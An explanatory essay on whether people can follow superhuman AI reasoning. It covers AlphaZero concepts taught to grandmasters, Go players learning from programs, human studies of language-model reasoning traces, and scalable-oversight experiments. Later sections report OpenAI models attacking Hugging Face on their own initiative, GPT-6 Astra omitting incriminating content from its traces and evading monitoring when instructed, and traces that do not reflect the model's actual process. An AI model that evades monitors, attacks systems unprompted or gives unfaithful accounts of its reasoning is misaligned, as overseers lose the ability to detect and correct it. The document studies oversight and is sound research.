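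Such a study would probably underestimate the danger. A label in a one-hour session is a weak reason to trust anything, and some participants would not believe it. The same people might trust a real superintelligence more after seeing it be correct for years.

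## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Another stand-in for a superintelligence is a program that is superhuman at only one game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment with such a program in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They extracted chess ideas from Google DeepMind's AlphaZero and tested whether four of the world's strongest players could learn them.

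### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules of chess and no human games. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these numbers to choose which continuations to explore, follows them several moves deep, and revises the estimates. AlphaZero played against itself, and the developers trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. As the network improved, the search improved too and gave the network better examples to learn from.

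McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, so a typical AlphaZero idea may be one that players already have. Schut and colleagues looked for the concepts that AlphaZero had learned and humans had not, which they write as *M* − *H*.

### From internal numbers to a concept

For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers. The researchers searched two layers, including layer 19, which produces 16,384 numbers. They assume a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, so that a weighted sum of the numbers gives a position's score on that concept. Earlier research supports this assumption fairly well, but the method will miss any concept the network stores in a more complicated way.

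Nobody labelled the concepts in advance. The researchers instead compared two lines of play from AlphaZero's search, the one it chose and one it rated worse. If the chosen line serves some purpose, such as gaining space, then positions along it should score higher on the matching concept than positions at the same depth in the rejected line. Let *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ be the network's numbers at step *t* of the chosen and rejected lines. The concept is the list of weights *v* that solves

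minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy these conditions as written, so a working version needs the chosen line to score higher by some margin. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also added rejected lines that branch off at later moves, so fewer sets of weights satisfy all the conditions.

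The researchers looked only at positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which gives it an expected score of about 61 percent against the other. Ideas that separate two players this strong are unlikely to be basic.

### The teachability and novelty filters

Many of the resulting vectors encoded familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered these out by keeping only concepts that could be taught to another AI agent.

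For each candidate, they collected *prototypes*, positions in which the concept's inequalities hold. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the test positions. They trained it to match the finished network's move probabilities on some prototypes, then tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any training from a stronger player might help. In the published examples, the student learned the concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it played such positions at a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play training. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

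The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through the network and estimated how many independent directions each set of internal numbers spans. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's play contains something extra. They then tried to rebuild each concept from *k* directions drawn from the human games, and again from *k* directions drawn from AlphaZero's:

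novelty score = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions.

They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every value of *k* they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

A concept counts as novel here if AlphaZero's games express it better than human games do, so some grandmaster may already have known such a concept without ever playing it. The players' reactions are separate evidence of whether the concepts were already known.

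### What the grandmasters did

The four players rank in the top 0.004 percent of internationally rated players, and all hold or have held world championship titles. Schut and colleagues chose them because people at the frontier of human knowledge should find it easiest to learn what lies just beyond it. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone of tasks that a learner can do with help but not alone.

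Each player received three or four concepts, different from those of the other players, and solved puzzles in three phases. In Phase 1, they looked for the best continuation in four positions per concept. In Phase 2, they saw the same positions again with the lines of play AlphaZero had calculated. In Phase 3, they faced new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, a count that evidently includes the Phase 1 positions twice.

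| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved. Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 percent). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one Phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king. A few moves later White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and goes on developing pieces. This sacrifice leaves White better with the black pawn on h6, but would be losing without it. Players have long provoked such weaknesses,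 but not usually to prepare a slow queen sacrifice. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

The players called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", but also found them hard. One described the positions as "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do". After seeing the solution, a player said the idea was "hard to spot". A player considered a plan from a second puzzle useful but "not natural".

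### Chance, practice and priming

With so few puzzles, luck could account for some of the gain. Grandmaster 4, for example, improved by a single puzzle. The puzzles were assigned to phases at random, so a player who had learned nothing would be no more likely to improve than to get worse. The chance that four such players would all improve is at most 1 in 16.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very poor explanation. That standard error looks too small. The results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of eleven puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, these results give a standard error of at least 0.3. On the most favourable assumptions, the average gain would still be statistically significant by the usual test, though not by much. The researchers call the study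 a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions need a larger one.

Practice is a more serious problem. A dozen extra puzzles will not improve a world champion's chess in general, but they may teach him what sort of answer scores well on this test. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, a player could learn to distrust the natural move and look for a quiet, strange one without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, which they call priming. They reply that top players already search routinely for non-obvious ideas and so are arguably less susceptible than weaker players, but they concede that the extent of the effect is unclear.

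Their reply is reasonable, but the human study lacked a control like the one in the AI experiment, which compared a student trained on the concept with one trained on random AlphaZero positions. The researchers could have added one by showing each player solutions for only half of the concepts in Phase 2, then testing the player on all of the concepts in Phase 3. Priming should raise scores on both halves, while learning a concept should raise them mainly on the half the player had studied.

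Other factors probably worked against the players. Their time was fixed, and the researchers think unlimited time might have produced deeper insight. The researchers also mention overthinking, which can lead a strong player away from a correct first choice. Finally, the players couldn't try a move and see AlphaZero's reply, which the researchers propose adding in future work.

### Finding the move and knowing the reason

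In Phase 3, players must apply an idea to a new position, which is the most demanding kind of comprehension test. But they are scored on agreement with AlphaZero's solution. A strong player usually narrows a position down to a few serious candidate moves, so he could pick the right one for a poor reason.

The researchers guarded against this to some degree by asking the players to summarise their thinking at every stage. They counted a right move with wrong reasoning as incorrect, according to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). That makes the scores better evidence of understanding than a count of matching moves would be. The scores also depend on someone's judgement of what the right reasoning was, and outsiders cannot check those judgements because the researchers withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

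Nobody has been able to state fully what the players learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop manoeuvre as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, but they warn that this description may not capture its depth. They also grant that a reader may not see what its example positions have in common. They mapped how the concept relates to ones humans have already named, and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. A player may therefore have acquired a skill that neither he nor the researchers can put into words, just as people, as Yampolskiy remarks, cannot explain how they recognise faces. Such a skill is useful, but an overseer who has it may still be unable to justify a decision to anyone else.

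The players saw a few lines of play from AlphaZero's search tree, written in ordinary chess notation. They did not see the full tree or the network's internal numbers, which together make up AlphaZero's reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that grandmasters can learn from these lines, but not that they can follow the process that produced them.

### What the selection leaves out

The teachability filter limits what we can conclude about AlphaZero's ideas in general. The players saw only concepts that another agent had already learned from examples, so the study could not have found that most of AlphaZero's novel ideas are unlearnable, even if that were true. Schut and colleagues exclude unteachable ideas from the start, because they define a concept as a unit of knowledge and test for it by showing that one agent can transfer it to another.

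Nobody knows how likely learnable concepts were to pass the filters compared with unlearnable ones, but a hypothetical calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a concept counts as learnable if performance on it improved in Phase 3, as it did for eight of the 13 tested. If the filters treated learnable and unlearnable concepts alike, about 62 percent of the original concepts would be learnable. If learnable concepts were ten times as likely to pass, the original odds would be a tenth of 8 to 5, and only about 14 percent would be learnable. At fifty times, it would be about 3 percent.

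The teachability filter removed 97.6 percent of the vectors, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the requirement for a student that seldom agreed with the teacher. Many of the discarded vectors probably encoded ideas that players know well or patterns that fitted one position, so the figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's thinking is beyond people. Using only positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed also pushed the selection towards harder ideas. The sample therefore overrepresents complex ideas and, among those, the ones that an agent can learn from examples.

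A concept that a neural network can learn is not necessarily one that a person can learn, and the preprint acknowledges that teachability may differ between AI and humans. The AI student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could adjust its weights over dozens of passes through the material. The grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts, which is consistent with this caveat, but four puzzles per concept are too few to show that a player failed to learn.

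Schut and colleagues set out to show that some superhuman knowledge exists and that humans can learn it. Selecting the most promising concepts makes sense for that purpose, and the study supports the claim. It is evidence against the view that people can never learn from reasoning that surpasses their own. To estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn, an experimenter would have to choose novel concepts at random, including some that the AI student failed to learn, and teach them all to the players in the same way.

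### What Go players learned without a teacher

The evidence from Go covers millions of decisions instead of about a hundred, and no researcher chose the lessons. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong programs soon became available to everyone. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, while no human has passed 3,900. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

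In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the best alternative. The quality of human decisions stayed nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in their games. The first new move in a game scored 0.61 points worse on the quality index than other moves before superhuman programs arrived, and 0.09 points worse afterwards.

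A natural experiment suggests that Go programs, rather than some other factor, caused the rise in players' skill after 2016. *Computers and chess masters*, a review article, describes a study in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

The players might have memorised the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying them. Shin and colleagues tested whether copying could explain the whole improvement. About 60 percent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 percent of games have already entered a new sequence by move 21. Players also responded better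 immediately after an opponent left the program's line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. Part of the improvement therefore carried over to unfamiliar positions.

The Go players may have learned good habits, such as a changed sense of which stones are worth defending, but the data cannot show whether they knew why those habits worked. Access to the program's reasons may have mattered. *Computers and chess masters* cites work by Choi and colleagues that dates the improvement to the release of a free program in early 2017, not to AlphaGo's victory the year before. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) similarly concludes that observing a program's reasoning seems to improve human decisions. In Go, this means seeing which continuations a program explored and how it rated them, much as the grandmasters did in Phase 2.

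In Choi and colleagues' data, the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The plateau may mark how much of the programs' skill people could absorb by ordinary study, or the easiest corrections may have come first and the rest will take a generation. In either case, people learned a good deal from programs they still had almost no chance of beating.

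### What a game supplies

Chess and Go have fixed rules that the program and the player both know completely. Every step in AlphaZero's reasoning is a legal move that the player can recognize, however strange its purpose. Conitzer's ants faced options that they had no concept for, but a chess player can list every option in a position within a minute and lacks only the reason for preferring one. A superintelligence that reasoned about medicine or government might use steps that its readers could not identify as steps.

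The board also gives AlphaZero and the grandmasters a common language. Schut and colleagues expect that communicating machine knowledge in other fields may require new words, a problem they avoided by teaching with puzzles. This method needs many positions that share one idea, and AlphaZero can generate them through self-play. Someone asked to approve a superintelligence's plan for an economy would have only that plan to study, with no similar cases to practice on.

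Chess and Go also have winners, so anyone can check a program's strength by scoring many games. Schut and colleagues could therefore treat AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, and Shin and colleagues could use KataGo to grade professionals. Outside games, a reader who disagrees with a superhuman system may have no independent way to find out which of them is right. Game results also help people learn, since a Go player who adopts a program's idea soon discovers whether it wins.

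A result from one superhuman system does not automatically carry over to a stronger one, even at the same game. After losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, the top-ranked player Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11 a few months later. Players who had mastered everything in the earlier program would still have been far behind its successor.

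There is little evidence from outside games. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, a 2026 study, cites both the grandmaster experiment and the research on Go, and calls gameplay "a rare example" of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems.

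## People reading the reasoning traces of current models

The grandmasters saw only a few lines of AlphaZero's play, but many language models write out their working in ordinary words. A reasoning model writes text called a reasoning trace before its final answer, and writing it makes the answer more accurate. Unlike a projection, a trace is something a machine produced for its own use. But the reasoning need not be superhuman, and in most of the experiments so far the readers could have solved the problems themselves.

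### The reader's story and the model's process

A trace reads like a person thinking aloud. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that this impression is misleading. In their analogy, you are solving a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds you lose all memory of what you have done. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write down intermediate results but not the mental arithmetic behind them, and you might use abbreviations that only you understand. Someone else reading the board could easily misunderstand how you were solving the problem.

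A language model works under a similar restriction, because each time it runs it adds only one token, a word or a fragment of a word. If *S*ₖ is the text after *k* tokens and *M*(*S*ₖ) is the token that the model computes from it, then

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ),

where ⊕ means adding the token to the end. The model does a great deal of calculation to choose each token, but nothing from that calculation carries over except what it could recompute from the text. Levy and colleagues therefore regard a trace as the stored state of a computation and not as a description of it.

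They illustrate the difference with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from the earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes each number in a list and reads the list to compute the next one needs the 14 to get to 42. But the list doesn't show the multiplications, so a reader who saw only the list could not be sure which rule the program had used. A second program might add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would work just as well, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would misunderstand all of them.

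A reader can therefore understand a trace in two senses. They can follow what the English sentences mean and how those sentences seem to support one another, or they can know what process in the model leads from one piece of text to the next. People could follow a superintelligence's machine-native reasoning only if researchers exposed the equivalent process in it.

The Catalan programs show that story and process can differ, but not that they usually do. We can expect a model trained on human writing to use "14" to mean fourteen, because its training text uses the number that way. Levy and colleagues leave open whether language could serve as both a working state and a faithful explanation. They also cite experiments in which the explanation did not match the process. Some models omitted factors that influenced their answers from their traces, and others that researchers had trained to write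 irrelevant text still answered correctly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) adds that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. So a reader who finds a mistake in a trace has not necessarily learned anything about its faithfulness.

### Which earlier sentence mattered?

One experiment that Levy and colleagues cite tested whether people can tell from a reasoning trace how the model produced it. The experimenters had two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school-level word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection. They then deleted one sentence from a trace and let the model continue from the shortened text. If the new next sentence meant something quite different from the original one, the original had depended on the deleted sentence. Another language model rated the similarity of the two versions from 1 to 10. The two models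 solving the problems always picked the most probable token, so that chance could not cause a difference.

Each question showed participants a problem, the trace up to a target sentence, and four of the earlier sentences. Only one of the four had changed the target sentence when deleted, and participants had to pick it. As a hint, they saw the opening words of what the model wrote without that sentence.

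The results cover 80 people, nearly all with a bachelor's or master's degree, who each answered 50 questions. They averaged 29 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 percent. Neither a technical degree nor familiarity with reasoning traces nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference.

Participants often agreed on an answer, but their shared choices were a poor guide to what the model would do. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them picked the same sentence, so they were not choosing at random. These popular choices were right on only ten of the 25 questions, or 40 percent. (The study's abstract gives 42 percent, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 comes to that.) Random guessing would get ten or more right about 7 percent of the time.

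In one problem, Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. In the target sentence, Qwen3 multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants traced this to an earlier sentence giving Charleston four times as many sheep as Seattle, the source of the 4. But deleting that sentence changed little, probably because the model repeats the same fact just before the target. The sentence giving Seattle 20 sheep was the one that mattered. Without it, the model began planning how to get from Charleston's total to Toulouse's instead of going straight to the multiplication.

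Anyone who chose the popular answer had understood the arithmetic, and probably every participant could have counted the sheep unaided. People failed even though the model did not reason better than they did. If readers someday fail the same test on a superhuman system's trace, the failure will not show that its ideas were beyond them, any more than getting lost in a badly written projection would.

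### What deleting a sentence measures

The test is also indirect. Deleting the sentence about Seattle changed what the model wrote next, but the number of sheep was still in the model's input as part of the original problem. The change may reflect how the model reasons, or only how it responds to a particular wording.

Another question suggests that wording matters a good deal. A customer buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60 percent of the price. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reaches a total of $64 and then, in the target sentence, expresses doubt about it. Most participants thought this doubt came from the step that calculated the discounted price. According to the test, it came from the opening words of the trace, "Okay, let's see." When the experimenters deleted them, the model went on to state the total. The opening may set a hesitant tone that makes later checking more likely,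 but it contributes nothing to the arithmetic.

Always choosing the most probable token can also make a small influence look large. Suppose the model gives a 41 percent probability to "Wait" and 40 percent to "Therefore". If deleting a phrase lowers the first by one point and raises the second by one, the model switches from always writing "Wait" to always writing "Therefore", and the rest of the sentence changes too. Elsewhere, a deletion might shift the probabilities by 30 points without changing which token is most probable, and the test would record no effect.

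Two changes would make the test more informative. The first is to run the model a hundred times with the original sentence, with a paraphrase of it, and with the sentence deleted, then compare how often each continuation appears. If the paraphrase has nearly the same effect as the deletion, the model was responding to the wording, but if only the deletion changes the model's behavior, the meaning mattered. The second is to test readers on human reasoning as well. One group of writers could continue a human solution with a sentence missing while another group continued it intact, and readers would guess which sentences had made a difference. Readers may do badly here too, in which case the 29 percent figure would mostly reflect the difficulty of the task, not something specific to machines.

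In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may not need its trace when a task is simple, and what it writes may then be a rationalization. On hard tasks, it has to use the text to reach the answer. GSM8K's easy problems let the experimenters rule out a lack of mathematical ability in their readers, but the models may also have relied less on their traces to solve them. Scores also varied by model, with participants scoring 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9 percent, worse than guessing, on Qwen3's.

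The experiment is good evidence that people cannot predict these traces from sentence to sentence, but much weaker evidence that they cannot follow the arguments. Someone who wants to know whether a model planned an attack does not need to know which sentence caused the next one, and investigators do learn important things from traces. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford noted that reading the models' traces was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*.

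### Readable, predictable, or correct

Other experimenters have asked people how understandable traces are. For *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) recruited 100 people and divided them into four groups of 25. Each participant saw five questions about which events happened at the same time, along with the relevant facts, an answer and one kind of trace. The first group read DeepSeek-R1's original traces. The second read summaries of those traces and the third read explanations of the answer, both written by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. The fourth read short traces that a conventional program had assembled by picking out the relevant facts.

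| Type of trace | Could follow each step (out of 5) | Mental demand (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's original | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Assembled by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small language models on each kind of trace. The original R1 traces, which people found hardest to read, gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The program's traces, which people liked best, were among the least useful for training. Text that helps train a model can therefore be unpleasant for people to read, though length may explain much of the dislike, since R1's traces are often long and the summaries were limited to 100 words.

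The ratings measure how clear the text is more than what it reveals about a model. Participants gave the program's traces 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, even though those traces didn't record any model's reasoning. The participants had read a neat argument for the answer and mistook it for an account of how the answer was produced.

Asking people to predict a model's answers can test that impression. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to an altered version rather than give their own. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be changed to specify a sports car. Participants predicted once without an explanation and again after reading one that GPT-4 had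 written, either as step-by-step reasoning or as a justification of an answer it had already given.

With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, and some of it may have come from seeing the question twice. The gain also depended on how the researchers had altered the question. When they added background facts, accuracy rose from 76 to 82 percent. When they changed an assumption, for instance by giving France a president where the original question assumed a king, it rose from 36 to 40 percent, still worse than a coin toss. The paper's abstract calls the improvement consistent, which is true of the language models also tested as readers but not of the people.

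The volunteers' comments help explain why confidence rose so much more than accuracy. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the altered question. Otherwise, a plausible detail could mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an explanation that persuades readers without helping them predict the model's answers.

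People do better at finding mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats and inserted a single error into some of the solutions. Fifty participants identified the faulty step 95.5 percent of the time in plain step-by-step solutions, but 52.2 percent of the time in solutions that applied a general template to the problem. The most popular format overall set out a plan before carrying it out, and participants found the faulty step in it only 57.1 percent of the time.

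These percentages rest on few answers, since each participant judged only one problem in each format in this part of the study. For example, the false alarm rate was 7.7 percent for plain solutions and 20.8 percent for solutions divided into smaller problems, which would fit two false alarms out of 26 and five out of 24. The solutions were also short, averaging about four steps. Even so, people evidently can often find a false step in machine-written reasoning when the subject is within their ability.

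Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, and the participants hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format. A person can see that a step is false without being sure how much the solution depends on it.

The results differ because the tasks require different knowledge. A trace needs only clear writing to get a high rating, but a reader has to follow the argument to find an inserted error. She needs to know the model's beliefs and habits to predict its answer to a new question, and one argument may not reveal them. To identify which sentence produced the next, she needs to know in detail how the model generated the trace.

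A program that adds ten to every Catalan number would produce a list that baffles a reader who does not know about the ten. She would rate it badly and report errors where there were none. Once told the rule, she could predict every later number, although the list would look no better. A model that reached its answers by one route and wrote a polished argument for another would produce the opposite pattern. Its readers would rate the argument highly and check it easily, but fail to predict what the model did next. If an experimenter used only one measure on a superintelligence's trace, the conclusion about whether people had understood it could depend on whether that measure was ratings, error checking or prediction.

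### Training that rewards only the answer

Future traces may be harder to read than today's because of how developers train reasoning models. In a common method, the model attempts a problem many times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes everything the model wrote in successful attempts more probable and everything in failed ones less so. If a successful attempt contains a line of private shorthand, training reinforces it as much as it would a clear sentence. Levy and colleagues observe that this kind of training puts no specific constraint on the trace as long as it serves the final answer.

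The model starts out writing like a human, and may continue to if that works. This process doesn't push it towards obscurity for its own sake, but training will favor an abbreviation, a mixture of languages or an odd use of a familiar word if it helps even slightly, and no reward for clarity counteracts this.

By one measure, traces had not become much harder for people to follow by late 2025. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored traces for *legibility*, whether a person could follow the text, and *coverage*, whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. They used difficult tests of science, mathematics and abstract puzzles, and scored each model only on the problems it had solved.

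| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned these scores from written instructions. Emmons and colleagues checked that its scores dropped when they encoded a trace, filled it with nonsense or removed an important step, but these checks do not show that people can follow the traces that scored well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2 percent for legibility in this study, while the people in Bhambri and colleagues' study rated its traces the hardest of four kinds to follow. The two studies used different problems, and the DeepMind instructions deliberately do not penalize length or wrong turns, which probably caused much of the human readers' annoyance. Unlike a person, a language model also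 does not tire while reading a long trace.

Some traces had minor readability problems. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese mid-trace, regardless of the user's language. The scoring model labeled some other traces circular or very convoluted. Emmons and colleagues warn that changes in training rewards could make traces less readable, and they suggest that developers use their scores to detect this.

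A trace can also become less useful while remaining readable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, reports that its traces are harder to monitor for misbehavior than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in a trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI's testers instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and does not attribute the greater difficulty of monitoring to obscure wording or to training that rewarded only final answers.

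For comprehension experiments, a missing step is a worse problem than an obscure one. Readers who struggle with shorthand may improve with practice, a glossary or more time, but none of these would help them find a consideration the model left out. They might still score very well on a test of the remaining text.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Models can also reason without writing anything down. A language model's layers work on vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the model converts the result into a single token only at the end.

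Converting the model's internal vector into a word discards a lot of information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers could hold 64,000, though a model need not use them all. COCONUT, an experimental method listed in Lim and colleagues' survey of reasoning formats, feeds the vector back into the model as the next input instead of turning it into a word, so the model can reason for several steps without producing text.

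A looped Transformer does something similar within the calculation of each token. It passes the vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces any output. If a model has *L* layers and runs a block of *B* of them *n* times, each token takes

*L* + (*n* − 1)*B*

layer-steps. With 60 layers and a block of 20 that runs five times, that comes to 140 steps instead of 60. Ordinary models already do much of their work between tokens, so looping increases the unwritten part of the reasoning and doesn't create it. It is attractive because it saves money. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing.

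According to Kahn, OpenAI used this design for part of GPT-6 Astra. The company's researchers replied that they had limited the design's use to keep the model's reasoning legible, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised to share more details later. Several safety experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If other companies extend the method, traces could become a small and unrepresentative part of what a model does.

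An experiment on this kind of reasoning would have to show participants a translation of the vectors, such as a description in words written by a second model, since nobody could follow a page of 4,000 numbers. The distinction between story and process would matter here too, because a fluent translator could produce a convincing description that had nothing to do with the vector's effects. The experimenter would need to test the translation against what the vector does.

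A simple first test uses arithmetic. Suppose a model works out (7 + 5) × 3 without writing down the sum, and the translator describes one of its vectors as "twelve". The experimenter copies that vector into the same place while the model is working out (2 + 4) × 3, which should come to 18. If the vector represents the number twelve, the answer should change to 36. Participants see the translation and the second problem, and predict what the model will answer after the swap. Another group makes the same prediction after seeing a translation of an unrelated vector. If the first group predicts better, it has learned something true about the process from the translation.

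If the groups do equally well, either the translation was poor or the readers could not use it. The experimenter can find out which by giving the translations to a simple program that reads the number and does the multiplication. If the program predicts the model's answers, the translations contained the information and the readers failed to use it.

This works because everyone knows the intermediate result of (7 + 5) × 3. For a problem that no human can solve, nobody could say in advance what a vector should contain, and it might represent something we have no word for. The experimenter could still swap vectors and test whether readers predicted the effects, perhaps after they had studied many examples with the same pattern, as the grandmasters studied positions that shared an idea.

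## Less able readers in place of humans facing a superintelligence

Most people in the experiments on reasoning traces faced almost no capability gap, meaning the difference in ability between the reasoning system and its reader. Experimenters can create a gap without a superintelligence by choosing a weaker reader, either a person who lacks the relevant training or a small language model. They can then use experts or an answer key to check whether the reader was right, which nobody could do if the reasoning came from a superintelligence.

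### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a design called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group has to get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help. Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that had a great deal of medical knowledge but by default wrote like a random internet user. People with no medical training would look for a way to get only sound advice from it, and doctors would only judge the results.

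A commenter on the post compared this to a business owner who needs a lawyer to write a contract. The lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants, and the owner cannot judge the clauses. The commenter wrote that people have had this problem for centuries, and that an owner who is also an expert in contracts would still usually get a much better contract.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test of the proposal at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They simplified it by using an answer key instead of experts and by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it. Five people took MMLU, the academic test from the persona studies, and five others took QuALITY, which asks about short stories of some 5,000 words. Most educated adults can answer QuALITY's questions after reading for 15 to 30 minutes,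 so the researchers allowed only five minutes. Participants answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it.

| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, answers combined | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
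| Four people with the model, answers combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored higher than people alone or the model alone. These scores exclude one participant per test who outperformed the model unaided, one with 84 percent on MMLU and the other with 89 percent on QuALITY. Excluding them fits the design, which needs participants who are less able than the model, but as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, it also makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help is useless.

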